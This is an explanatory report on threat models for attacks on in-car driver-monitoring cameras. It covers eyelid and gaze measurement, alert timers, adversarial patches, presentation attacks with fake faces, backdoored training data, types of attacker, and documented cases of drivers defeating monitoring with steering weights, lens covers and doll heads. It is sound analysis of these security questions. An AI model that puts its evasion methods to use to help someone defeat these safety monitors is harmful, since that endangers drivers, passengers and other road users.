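# Threat Models for Adversarial Attacks on In-Vehicle Perception Systems

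## What do cameras inside a car do, and what is a threat model for them?

In-vehicle perception systems are the sensors and software a car uses to detect its surroundings and monitor its occupants. Outward-facing perception, called road-scene perception, detects signs, lanes, vehicles and people. Inward-facing perception is newer. Its main part is the driver-monitoring system, a camera and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive, awake and present, and that warn the driver or restrict the car if not. Both kinds of perception depend on machine-learning models, which people can fool with specially constructed inputs. A threat model describes who would attack a given system this way, what they want, know and can access, and what would count as success.

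Cabin cameras became ordinary equipment within a few years. A2MAC1, which dismantles cars to analyse their components, has interior cameras in its database only from 2018 onwards, according to an interview in *Pioneering In-Cabin Monitoring*, a survey by the German applied-research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. Smart Eye, one supplier, says on its product page *Driver Monitoring System (DMS)* that its system is in more than 6 million cars. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a distraction warning, as Shu reported in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026).

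### Where the cameras sit

According to A2MAC1 figures from May 2024, about 60% of driver-monitoring cameras are on the steering column or around the instrument cluster, 25% are on the A-pillar (the post between the windscreen and front door) and 7% are at the rear-view mirror. A camera's position affects what can block its view. For example, a camera on the column films the face from below, past the rim of the wheel, where a hand may be in the way. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the European car-safety rating programme's test rules, lists a hand at twelve o'clock on the wheel among the obstructions that a system must either tolerate or report to the driver.

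More than half of the interior sensors in A2MAC1's breakdown are monochrome cameras with their own near-infrared lamps, which emit light just beyond the visible range. Colour cameras are the second most common type. They mostly sit near the front roof module, view the whole cabin and are used for photographs and video. Only 4% of the sensors measure depth, either with two lenses or by timing reflected light. The typical driver-monitoring camera therefore produces a flat image, and its software has to infer distance and shape.

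Other cabin systems check seat belt use and detect children left behind in a parked car. From 2026, Euro NCAP gives higher scores to cars that detect whether people wear their seat belts correctly, and its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) scores belt use separately from driver attention. Incorrect use includes running the belt behind the back and fastening the buckle with no belt across the body. Systems that look for children must detect movement, breathing or heartbeat. Carmakers mostly use radar or ultrasound for the rear seats, so a printed picture would have little effect on these systems.

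Face recognition is closer to driver monitoring. It can confirm that a person is allowed to drive the car or authorise a payment, and some manufacturers run it on the same camera. However, under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which set the technical requirements for distraction warnings, the warning system may use camera images but may not identify the person in them.

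### One frame, from the lamp to the warning

Suppose a driver on a motorway at night looks down at a phone. Near-infrared lamps beside the camera light the driver's face, and the sensor turns the reflected light into a grey image. Early systems used 850-nanometre light, which silicon sensors detect well but people can see as a deep red glow in the dark. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) describes the move to 940-nanometre light, which is invisible and subject to less than half as much interference from sunlight.

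Software then finds the face in the image and marks points, called landmarks, at the corners of the eyes, along the eyelids and around the mouth. It uses the arrangement of these points to calculate the head pose, meaning how far the head has turned sideways and tilted up or down. A further step estimates where the eyes point. *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, which computes head pose and gaze relative to the camera, then converts both into the coordinates of the outside world to determine whether the driver is looking at the road. If a classifier detects sunglasses, the method uses head pose alone.

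Euro NCAP's testers distinguish "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which the head stays forward and only the eyes move. With that fallback, a system that has lost sight of the eyes can still detect owl movements, but it will miss a driver who lowers only their eyes to read a phone.

Eyelids need a separate calculation. A common measure is the eye aspect ratio, which *InCarEmo* (2026), a paper on a dataset of in-cabin recordings, gives as

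$$\mathrm{EAR}=\frac{\lVert p_2-p_6\rVert+\lVert p_3-p_5\rVert}{2\,\lVert p_1-p_4\rVert}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_4$ are the corners of the eye, and the other four points form two pairs, each with one point on the upper lid and one on the lower. An eye 30 pixels wide whose lids are 9 pixels apart at both pairs has a ratio of 18/60, or 0.30. When the lids close to 3 pixels apart, the ratio falls to 0.10. The software compares each frame's ratio with a fixed threshold and reports the share of frames below it, called PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure). With a threshold of 0.20 and 20 frames a second, 180 low frames in one minute would give a PERCLOS of 15%. The gap between the lids differs by only six pixels between an open and a closed eye in this example, so a small, steady error in the landmarks is enough to change the result.

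One frame never triggers a warning by itself, because people blink and check their mirrors. The European rule sets a timer. If the driver's gaze stays in the zone more than 30 degrees below eye level for 3.5 seconds, at 50 km/h or faster, the car must warn; from 20 km/h the limit is 6 seconds. Euro NCAP, whose ratings are voluntary, works with a wider set of states:

| Driver state | What the system observes | Time |
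|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distractions | Repeated glances away | 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Microsleep | Closed eyes | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Closed eyes | 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road after a distraction warning, or closed eyes | 3 seconds after the warning, or 6 seconds of closure |

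Some designs skip the landmarks. Ahsani and Khalaj (2025), in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware*, built a prototype around a single colour camera and trained a model on about 800,000 images to sort each whole frame into one of 17 behaviours, among them texting with the left hand, yawning and sleeping. For every frame $t$ and behaviour $c$ the model outputs a probability $p_t(c)$. An alert fires only if

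$$p_{t-i}(c)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every } i=0,1,\dots,K-1$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set at 0.75 by default and $K$ at roughly one second of video, or 20 frames. A newer approach hands the job to a general video model. In the *StreamingClaw Technical Report* (2026) the monitoring function is a short written description of what to look for, with three grades of alert: the lowest for a lowered head or a phone, the middle one for yawning and the highest for closed eyes.

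Once the system has made its decision, it usually responds first with sound and a visual signal. Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring* describes a vibrating seat or a pulse of the brakes for drivers who do not react. Euro NCAP also rewards cars that allow for a distracted driver's slower reaction by issuing the collision warning or braking automatically at least 200 milliseconds earlier than they would for an attentive driver. If the driver stays unresponsive, an emergency function should bring the car to a safe stop or below 10 km/h. Under the American insurers' safety institute's rating scheme, as Fraunhofer IOSB summarises it, a driver who ignores the warnings should also lose the assistance system for the rest of the trip.

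The sanction concerns Level 2 driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while the human must supervise at all times. The levels range from 0, fully manual driving, to 5, full autonomy. Monitoring matters more at Level 2 because a driver with little to do has more chance to look away. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) reflects this by capping the score for assistance at the score for driver engagement. A car that earns 90 points for its steering and speed control but 60 for keeping the driver engaged receives 60.

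Li and colleagues divide the output of road-scene perception into a semantic layer, which detects and classifies things such as pedestrians and lane markings, and a physical layer, which gives their positions, speeds and sizes. Cameras are better for the semantic layer, while radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, are more reliable for the physical layer. Road-scene systems have to handle many objects at any distance and in any weather, and their output feeds into steering and braking. A driver-monitoring camera, by contrast, watches one person at a nearly constant distance under its own lamps, and it usually outputs a judgement about that person over the last few seconds.

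### Ways to deceive a camera

An adversarial input is anything placed before a sensor, or into its data, to make the system misjudge. In the simplest, purely digital example, someone alters the pixel values of a stored image too slightly for a person to notice, and the model's output changes from "eyes closed" to "normal driving". Doing this in a moving car would require access to the data between camera and processor, which physical attacks do not need.

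An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that a computer has optimised to change a model's output. The attacker starts from an arbitrary pattern, calculates how each part affects the output and adjusts it, repeating this over many images, angles and lighting conditions so that the patch still works in the physical world. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to real-world demonstrations of related attacks on road-scene perception that used manipulated traffic signs and patterns on pedestrians' clothing. Inside a car, an equivalent would be a patterned cap that lowers the model's estimate of the driver's drowsiness.

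A presentation attack requires no optimisation. The attacker shows the sensor a fake, such as a photograph of an alert face, a mask or a dummy head. The perception model may work exactly as designed and still be wrong because the scene is false. A fake must resemble the owner to fool a face lock, but any plausible face could fool a distraction warning that the European ban prevents from identifying the driver. The ban does not prevent manufacturers from checking that the face belongs to a live person.

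Backdoors enter much earlier, when someone plants behaviour during training that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. For example, if a contaminated training set labels sleeping drivers in a certain style of red-framed glasses as "awake", the finished model could detect sleep correctly in every ordinary test and fail only for a driver who wears those frames. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) addresses the problem for models that output a number instead of a category, such as those that estimate head pose or gaze angle.

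Research on these methods began with the view outside the car. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) noted that researchers had thoroughly explored attacks on signals from outside the vehicle, but the extent of the risk to cabin cameras was still unknown.

### The five parts of a threat model

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* bases its threat model on the adversary's objectives and capabilities and the assets to be protected. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) classifies attacks by type, by the attacker's knowledge and by whether they target a specific output class. For a cabin camera, five parts are enough: the attacker, the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the condition for success.

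Threat models classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and calculate which change to the input will change the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge. Black-box attackers often compute the attack on a substitute model and use it against the real one, hoping that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. This is called transfer, and how well it works against a given car has to be tested. Even a black-box attacker can know roughly how long the deception must last, because some alert timings are public. The European timers appear in the regulation, and Fraunhofer IOSB reports that China's recommended standard specifies an alert when the driver's eyes are closed for 2 seconds or the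 head is turned 45 degrees for 3 seconds.

A driver who wants to doze while Level 2 assistance steers might wear glasses with open eyes printed on the lenses. The attacker is the driver, so this is an owner-approved attack, meaning tampering that the vehicle's owner or driver knows about and wants. The goal is to keep the assistance running without a sleep warning. The driver has black-box knowledge, because they can observe only whether the car issues a warning, but they can make any number of attempts. They have access to their own face and everything else in the cabin for as long as they like, but not to the software.

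The success condition needs the most care. In this case, the attack might count as successful if, on a closed track at 100 km/h with assistance on, the driver can keep their eyes shut for ten seconds in nine trials out of ten without the car issuing a warning or a notice that the camera is obstructed. Ten seconds is well past the three that Euro NCAP counts as sleep. Including the obstruction notice rules out cruder methods, such as taping over the lens. Tape would stop the camera from detecting sleep, but the European rule requires a failure signal when the sensor measures no light, and Euro NCAP expects a notice within ten seconds if very dark sunglasses defeat the system. An experiment that counts only how often a model misreads still images tests neither the timer nor the obstruction check, so its success rate is little evidence that the attack would work for this driver.

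Defining the attacker's goal precisely also shows who has no reason to attack. European rules require that drivers be able to switch off the distraction warning by hand, although it returns at the next start. An owner who only dislikes the noise in ordinary driving can therefore switch it off instead of deceiving the camera. Drivers have a stronger motive to deceive the camera when the car provides assistance only if the driver is attentive.

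### Evasion and induced alarm

The dozing driver's attack is an evasion, which stops the driver-monitoring system from detecting inattention. An induced alarm makes the system report inattention when the driver is paying attention. The two attacks belong in separate threat models, even though they exploit the same camera and possibly the same model.

Evasion mostly benefits the driver, who accepts a risk that passengers and other road users share without having agreed to it. A third party, meaning someone who acts without the knowledge of the owner or driver, could also attempt evasion, but the attack would have no effect until the driver became drowsy or distracted. An induced alarm doesn't benefit the driver, so the attacker is probably a third party and the driver is the first victim. This attack exploits the same escalation that protects a sleeping driver. It can cause repeated false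 warnings, withdraw assistance and, if the system classifies the driver as unresponsive, make the car slow down in traffic.

The two attacks also differ in their technical demands. The prototype by Ahsani and Khalaj raises an alert only when one alarm behaviour has a probability of 0.75 or more for twenty consecutive frames. An induced alarm must sustain that score for all twenty frames, while an evasion only has to push it below 0.75 in one frame of every twenty. The model does not have to classify the driver as attentive, provided that no alarm behaviour keeps a high score. A patch that works only at some head angles might therefore succeed as an evasion but fail as an induced alarm. The European timer is less exposed to such brief interruptions because they must not reset it. The manufacturer has to allow for interruptions of at least 50 milliseconds, the length of one frame at 20 frames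 a second. A high threshold does not offer much protection by itself either. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* cites evidence that the raw confidence values of neural networks are highly unreliable under adversarial attack.

A lower threshold or a shorter timer would make evasion harder, but it would make it easier for an attacker to trigger a false alarm. The European rule also requires designers to minimise false alarms in real driving, which limits how sensitive they can make the system. According to Fraunhofer IOSB, Euro NCAP plans to count such alarms on public roads.

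## Who could place a deceptive input inside the cabin, and what access would they have?

Possible attackers differ in whether the owner or driver approves of the tampering. In *PSP Framework*, which develops a method for rating vehicle-security risks, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) classify an attack as "insider" if the owner knows of it and approves, even when an outside workshop does the work, and as "outsider" if a third party acts without the owner's knowledge.

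A mechanic who fits a device that defeats driver monitoring carries out an owner-approved attack if the customer ordered it, and a third-party attack otherwise. The two attacks differ in whether the driver cooperates. A driver who wants the attack to work will sit where it works best, put the device back when it slips and hide it before an inspection, while one who doesn't know about it may disrupt the attack by moving the seat, cleaning the dashboard or throwing the device away.

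Oberti and colleagues were considering engine tampering, which usually benefits the owner. With cabin cameras, the owner and the driver often have opposing interests. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016), a study of attackers in vehicle communication, notes that an owner can use a car's built-in tracking to spy on people who borrow it. An attack on a cabin camera counts as owner-approved if either the owner or the driver approves of it. This includes a lorry driver deceiving the employer's camera, even though the employer owns the lorry and would object. A robotaxi rider is neither owner nor driver, so tampering by a rider is a third-party attack.

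Owner-approved attacks can also support a trade, because the people who want them will pay. Oberti and colleagues cite engine tuning and devices that defeat emission controls. In its simplest form, their estimate of the market value of such an attack is

$$MV = VS\cdot PEA\cdot PPIA$$

where $VS$ is the number of vehicles sold, $PEA$ the share of owners who might want the attack and $PPIA$ the highest price they would pay. Suppose that a carmaker sells 100,000 cars of one model, that 2% of the owners want to silence the camera and that each would pay $50. The market is then worth $100,000. The number of units needed to break even is

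$$BEP=\frac{FC\cdot n}{PPIA-VCU}$$

with $FC$ the fixed cost of development, $VCU$ the cost of each unit and $n$ the number of competing attackers. At $20,000 for development and $10 a unit, a single seller breaks even at 500 units. With four sellers the figure rises to 2,000, which is every interested owner. A stranger who wants to harm a driver has no such customers to pay for the development.

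### The driver

Drivers have more time in the cabin than anyone else. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes five kinds of attacker by their access to a vehicle's electronics. An owner has unlimited time and can buy spare units to practise on. An unauthorised third party has minutes to hours with the victim's vehicle, which Breier and Hou rate as difficult. The profiles cover attacks on chips and circuit boards, and Breier and Hou caution that deceiving a sensor needs its own ratings. The access times still apply to a cabin camera, although a stranger can leave a printed object behind much more easily than remove and refit a control unit.

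Drivers also have a legitimate reason to be in the cabin, so they are unlikely to arouse suspicion by putting on glasses, changing a seat cover or hanging something from the mirror.

Their third advantage is that the warning gives them feedback. Under the European timer, a driver who looks down at 50 km/h learns within a few seconds whether a trick has worked, because the car either warns or stays silent. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) describes such a driver, who cannot inspect the model and sticks a printed patch on a dash camera so that the software classifies distracted driving as safe. The method needs more detailed feedback than a warning, however, because it measures how much the model's error changes after each small change to the patch. A production car reveals only whether the evidence has crossed the warning threshold.

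Even this coarse signal is valuable if the driver can repeat the test. Suppose that one in twenty designs works on a particular car. The chance that at least one of 30 designs works is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{30}\approx 0.79$$

while a stranger with a single attempt has a 5% chance. The calculation treats the designs as independent, which flatters the driver, since a camera that defeats one design will probably defeat similar ones. Silence can also mislead. The car may not have warned because it was travelling too slowly or because a brief glance at the road counted as attention. And a driver who tests an evasion in traffic has to be inattentive to do so.

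An owner who deceives the driver-monitoring system can sleep or use a phone while Level 2 assistance steers, and sellers have already offered drivers model heads for this purpose. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* describes the owner as a rational attacker who will probably not carry out a hack that costs more than it is worth, and whose attacks usually affect one vehicle.

Breier and Hou argue that the analysis should include the owner as an attacker whenever the damage reaches other people. One of their examples is a disabled safety monitor. They call the owner "easily overlooked". The vehicle-security standard rates harm to road users, so an owner who attacks their own car can seem to be outside its scope.

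### Drivers whose employer is watching

Klepper (2026), in *It's about safety, not a peep show*, describes driver-facing cameras as a standard part of many fleets' safety programmes. These systems rely heavily on AI and record short clips when an event triggers them. Commercial drivers therefore have two reasons to try to evade them that private motorists lack. They may want to avoid discipline, and they may want some privacy in a cab where they may also sleep.

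Known cases involve covered lenses. Justia's *Stern Produce Company, Inc. v. NLRB* (2024) summarises one that reached a US federal appeals court. A delivery driver covered the truck's inward camera during a lunch break, and a supervisor texted the driver that this broke company rules. The labour board held that the text gave the driver, a known union supporter, the impression that the company was monitoring union activity. The court disagreed, noting that the company stated in its manuals that it could monitor drivers at any time. Because the driver was parked, the case is evidence of a wish for privacy but provides little evidence about inattentive driving.

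A second case is closer to evasion. According to CDLLife's *Fired fuel truck driver sues over whistleblower retaliation*, a California company gave a driver a written warning in August 2025 for allegedly using a phone at the wheel and covering the camera. The driver refused to sign it, and three days after the warning the company dismissed the driver for the phone violation. The driver sued, alleging that the dismissal was partly retaliation for reporting unsafe equipment. In the truckers' forum thread *AI Driver Facing Cameras, how's it going?*, one driver describes covering the lens when parked, and another reports having had tape over it for a long time. These posts are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the court cases.

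Covering a lens is cruder than deceiving the software behind it, and a manager can notice that the picture has gone dark. An effective deception would be harder to notice, because if the software doesn't report an event, there is no clip to review unless something else triggers the recording. There is no known case of such a deception.

These drivers also get worse feedback when the response comes from the office. In the Stern Produce case, the text arrived hours after the driver covered the lens, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Enforcing policy to keep vehicle dashcam on at all times* (2024). One forum member's employer warns drivers the first time they are caught covering the camera while moving and fires them the second time. That leaves two attempts, which in the earlier example would cut the chance of success from 79% to 10%.

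An attacker who induces a false alarm could get an employed driver fired without causing a crash. The California lawsuit alleges that the camera system generated "distraction incidents" and that several people in the company could see them through a shared portal. A hostile colleague who uses the same lorry on another shift would have regular access to the cab and a motive to create false incidents. This attacker is hypothetical, but would have better access than most third parties.

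### Passengers and robotaxi riders

An ordinary passenger has access to the cabin for the whole journey, and often for many journeys. A passenger who helps a willing driver deceive the camera takes part in an owner-approved attack. One who wants to annoy the driver could attempt an induced alarm and would know at once whether it had worked, because passengers hear the same warnings as the driver. However, the passenger would also be at risk if the car slowed suddenly, and would be the obvious suspect. Passengers might also attempt evasion for their own reasons, such as to hide an unfastened seat belt from the occupant-monitoring system.

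A robotaxi has no driver to monitor, and its cabin cameras serve other purposes. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* lists uses that include checking that riders follow the rules, finding lost items and helping in emergencies. A rider might want to hide a violation of Waymo's rules, which ban alcohol, allow no more than four riders and generally require people who ride alone to be at least 18.

Riders already try to get around passenger limits. Motor1's *How Do They Know?* describes a group that tried to bring a fifth person and then received a call. When the software flags a passenger for breaking the rules, staff can review the video and in some cases end the trip. But a rider who keeps the software from raising a flag may never come to their attention, so staff review protects less against evasion than it seems to.

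Age checks give under-age riders a motive to look older. In Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*, what sounded like a human representative asked a rider mid-journey whether she was over 18 and whether the account was hers. She said yes and apparently did not have to show identification. As long as a spoken answer is enough, an under-age rider gains little from a printed pattern or a mask. Waymo denies using facial recognition to identify passengers, so there should also be no stored face to impersonate.

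Riders cannot easily rehearse an attack. They can book another ride but may not get the same car, and each booking links the attempt to an account. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* forbid tampering with installed equipment or bringing instruments intended to measure or reverse-engineer the vehicle. Both companies can suspend a rider.

A false alarm could have serious consequences. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* describes two 15-year-olds who, according to police in San Mateo, California, were drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo car. Waymo's systems detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, and the company then disabled the car and contacted the police. Officers, who had received a report of a firearm, carried out what they called a high-risk stop and later released the teenagers to their parents. It is unclear from the article whether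 software or staff mistook the toys for a weapon. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that even innocent behaviour can bring out the emergency services. Someone who left an object that triggered such a response would probably harm the next rider, whose identity they could not know.

### Renters, valets and mechanics

A previous renter has days alone with the car and receives its warnings, so they are better informed than any other stranger on the list. They can test an object in the car that the victim will drive, but only on their own face and only until they return the car. Cleaners may remove the object before the next customer arrives. A malicious renter also has no obvious gain, because the rental company decides who drives the car next.

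Valets have minutes of access to the cabin. *A Formal Model to Facilitate Security Testing in Modern Automotive Systems* (2018) counts valets and car-sharers as drivers because they have permission to drive. That permission doesn't cover leaving anything behind. Existing precautions address a different risk, the exposure of personal data. For example, the valet mode that Asia Business Daily's *From Starting the Engine to Payment with Fingerprint Recognition* describes for a Genesis car hides the owner's home address and phone book on the screen, but it would not stop a valet from placing an object in the camera's view.

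Mechanics have the car for hours or days, with tools and an excuse to touch the trim around the camera, and may see it again at its next service. *A Formal Model* notes that an "evil mechanic" has access to many cars at once, and *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) classes mechanics, technicians and employees who abuse legitimate access as malicious insiders. Since a mechanic could tamper with the camera directly, placing a deceptive object in front of it would be a roundabout choice. A more plausible case is a mechanic whom the owner has asked to defeat the camera.

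### A thief facing face unlock

A thief wants the system to accept them as the owner, which is called impersonation. Genesis (2021) announced a system that uses near-infrared cameras and deep learning to recognise the driver's face and open the doors. According to KED Global, the camera is on the pillar between the front and rear doors, so the thief can attempt the attack from outside the car. The thief sees immediately whether the door opens and can keep trying until someone notices or the system stops accepting attempts.

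A fake face that unlocked the door would give a thief the contents of the cabin but would not start the engine. CAR magazine's *Genesis launches face recognition for cars* notes that neither the owner's face nor a picture of it is enough to start the car, and KED Global reports that the driver starts it with a fingerprint.

The fakes can be simple. Biometric Update's *Swiss team claims to make stripped down biometric presentation attack detection* reports that scientists at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, say a tablet showing the authorised person's photograph defeats some systems. For Idiap's *VFPAD* dataset, researchers used a near-infrared camera on the steering wheel to record printed photographs, screens, rigid masks and silicone masks in the driver's seat. Kotwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) tested a detector on this dataset, and it distinguished real faces from fakes with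 about 98% overall accuracy. That figure combines errors on real and fake faces, so it does not give a thief's chance of success with a particular mask. No one is known to have stolen a car by opening it with a fake face.

### Suppliers and remote intruders

A supplier has access to the car before it is sold. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of security chips in vehicles, rates the impact of a supply-chain attacker as very high because one compromise can affect whole product lines. Breier and Hou exclude supply-chain attacks from their profiles because the opportunity and the evidence are of a different kind. A supplier would mainly attack cabin cameras through poisoned training data or altered software, neither of which requires an object in the cabin.

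A remote intruder also needs no time in the car but must first break into its network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers an intruder who feeds false images to a driver-assistance system to stop a vehicle gently and steal it or rob its cargo. This is one of the few clear financial motives for deceiving a car against its driver's wishes. The same robber could in principle want to trigger a false alarm about the driver, because a car that classifies its driver as unresponsive should also come to a safe stop.

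### Could a gift carry the attack?

A malicious outsider's most promising plan is to have the driver bring the object into the car. *Who Killed My Parked Car?* (2018), a study of attacks that immobilise vehicles, assumes an attacker who compromises a plug-in diagnostic device in advance and gains remote control once the driver connects it. A patterned cap or a pair of glasses, given as a present or sold online, would get into the car in the same way and might stay there for months. Unlike the diagnostic device, it would give the attacker no way to correct a mistake.

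If an attacker gave the driver a cap that triggered false warnings, the driver would soon suspect the cap, because the warnings would start whenever they wore it. An evasion attack, in which the cap suppresses warnings, is much harder to notice because an attentive driver expects none.

The object would still have to meet several conditions at once. The driver has to wear it in the camera's view, and the pattern has to survive printing, movement and near-infrared light. It must also fool a model that the attacker cannot inspect, and it must not trigger an obstruction notice. A patient attacker can practise on a copy of the system first. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), which concerns the forward camera, assumes that the attacker studies a bought or rented car with the same software as the victim's, and Breier and Hou include an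 analyst who works on a spare unit without a time limit. A stranger who gets only one attempt on the victim may therefore have already made hundreds on a copy. But the attacker cannot learn the victim's face, posture or habits from the copy, or find out from it about a later software update.

The gift is close to useless against a chosen person, partly because it has no effect until the driver is inattentive. Suppose the driver wears the cap on half of all journeys, the pattern works on half of those, and the driver becomes dangerously drowsy on one journey in 1,000. The camera system would then fail to give a needed warning once in 4,000 journeys, or once in eight years for someone who makes 500 journeys a year. Most missed warnings would not end in a crash.

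On the same assumptions, ten thousand caps in use would suppress about 1,250 needed warnings a year. A seller could reach that scale only if the pattern worked in many cars or the buyers all drove the same model, and investigators could buy the product and test it. The seller would also need a reason to harm strangers at random, even though drivers who want an evasion would pay for one openly. The cargo robber has a better motive but needs the car to stop at a chosen place and time, and a printed pattern cannot control either. An accessory with its own electronics might, but it would need a power supply and a radio link, and the hardware would be left behind as evidence. No known attack of either kind has reached a car on the road.

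The table applies these distinctions to each candidate. "Real case" means that someone deceived or blocked a cabin camera in a vehicle in use.

| Attacker | Kind | Goal and gain | Person harmed | Time in the cabin | Ability to return | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of own car | Owner-approved | Evasion, to sleep or use a phone | Driver, passengers, other road users | Unlimited | Always | Yes, with props such as model heads |
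| Employer-monitored driver | Owner-approved (by the driver) | Evasion, to avoid discipline or gain privacy | Other road users, driver, employer | Whole shifts | Daily, at the risk of dismissal | Yes, by covering the lens |
| Passenger | Either | Evasion for the driver or to hide belt misuse; induced alarm as a prank | Everyone in the car, other road users | One journey | Often | None known |
| Robotaxi rider | Third-party | Evasion of age, number or conduct rules; induced alarm against a later rider | Rider, operator, next rider | One ride | By booking again, perhaps in another car | Rule-breaking, but no known deception of the software |
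| Previous renter | Third-party | Induced alarm or evasion; no clear gain | Next renter | Days | Only by renting again | None known |
| Valet | Third-party | Induced alarm or evasion; a grudge or payment | Driver | Minutes | Rarely | None known |
| Mechanic | Either | Evasion as a paid service; sabotage | Driver, other road users | Hours to days | At the next service | None known |
| Thief at a face lock | Third-party | Impersonation, to take the contents or, with a second credential, the car | Owner | None before the door opens | Until someone notices | None known |
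| Accessory seller | Either | Evasion for paying drivers; hidden evasion or alarm for sabotage | Driver, other road users | None in person; the object stays for months | No, except through new products | Yes for willing buyers; none known against unknowing ones |
| Supplier | Third-party | Evasion or induced alarm across a product line | Drivers of every affected car | None needed; access before sale | Possibly through updates | None known |
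| Remote intruder | Third-party | Induced alarm to stop a car; evasion | Driver, cargo owner | None | While the network access lasts | None known |

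## How have drivers deceived attention monitoring in practice?

Drivers first deceived systems that monitored the steering wheel. Early Level 2 systems checked for hands on the wheel, usually by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a resting hand exerts. When carmakers began to monitor the driver's face as well, some drivers covered the camera, and later drivers put a fake face in front of it.

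### Weights on the steering wheel

A weight fixed to one side of a steering wheel can deceive a torque sensor, which measures force regardless of its source. The best-known such product was the $199 Autopilot Buddy, named after Tesla's assistance system. Electrek, an electric-car news site, described it as simply a weight made to fit a Tesla wheel. Tesla bloggers and video-makers promoted it. The sellers called it a "nag reduction device", after the owners' word for the reminder to hold the wheel. Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* reports that the sellers' disclaimers said the product was not meant for hands-off driving and was "designed for closed track use only".

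The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, did not accept this. Its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced a cease-and-desist letter that gave the company until 29 June 2018 to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution. NHTSA has authority over such products because it regulates aftermarket devices as motor vehicle equipment. It objected that the product's primary function was to disable a safeguard. The letter dealt with one seller, but Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* notes that copies persisted.

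Weights also worked on other makes. *Turns Out You Can Trick All Driver-Assist Systems, Not Just Tesla's* (Oliva, 2021) describes a 2021 *Car and Driver* test of 17 cars, including most major brands, on a closed course. With hands off the wheel at 60 mph, the quickest systems shut down within 21 seconds, while a Hyundai's took 91. An ankle weight on the wheel deceived the monitoring in most of the cars, but failed in the BMW and the Mercedes, whose wheels sense touch instead of force. The testers then moved to the passenger seat with the assistance running. This worked in every car, although most needed a weight on the driver's seat.

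### From the wheel to the camera

Tesla built cabin cameras into its cars before it used them to monitor drivers. Consumer Reports reported that in May 2021 an owner photographed release notes announcing that the camera could now detect inattention while Autopilot was engaged. Electrek's *Tesla app code reveals cabin camera will verify driver before FSD* dates the larger change to 2024, when the camera replaced wheel torque as the main monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is also a Level 2 system.

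Cameras make evasion harder, and the American Automobile Association's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) measured by how much in a road test. Researchers drove four cars on a California toll road at 63 mph, each behind a lead vehicle and with a colleague watching the traffic from the passenger seat. A Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester had infrared cameras facing the driver. A Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. The Tesla had a cabin camera, but its software did not yet use it for monitoring. In some ten-minute runs, the drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked away until an alert came. In others, they tried to prevent alerts without any device, using only small steering inputs and head and eye movements.

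| Type of monitoring | Average time between alerts, driver looking away | Average time between alerts, driver trying to prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 5 to 8 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Steering wheel only | About 57 seconds | 339 seconds |

Some drivers of the wheel-sensing cars completed a run without an alert. Because runs were limited to ten minutes, 339 seconds is probably an underestimate. In three of the four cars, the intervals were longer at night. Darkness had made no notable difference when the drivers simply looked away, so AAA attributes the increase to practice, and private owners can practise for far longer than these drivers did.

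The cars with camera monitoring still required drivers to glance at the road occasionally, so drivers who avoided alerts kept some awareness of the traffic. A driver who shows the camera a false face can avoid alerts without looking at the road.

### Covers over the lens

Tesla drivers in China first responded to stricter camera monitoring with webcam covers, according to newmobility.news' *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads*. Besides the noise of the warnings, drivers had a week-long lockout to avoid, which the system can impose for persistent distraction. A cover hides the evidence of inattention rather than faking attention, so it works only if the software lets the car carry on without a picture.

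Tesla then sent out a notice that obstructing the camera would disable the driver-assistance features, and by the same account the model heads appeared after that. Press reports differ on when the stricter monitoring began. newmobility.news and Miami Herald's *People Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Tesla's Driver Monitoring System* place it in a 2025 software update, while Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* connects it with the recent launch of FSD in China. Sellers may have needed months to find a way around the new monitoring if it began with the 2025 update, but much less time if it began with the China launch.

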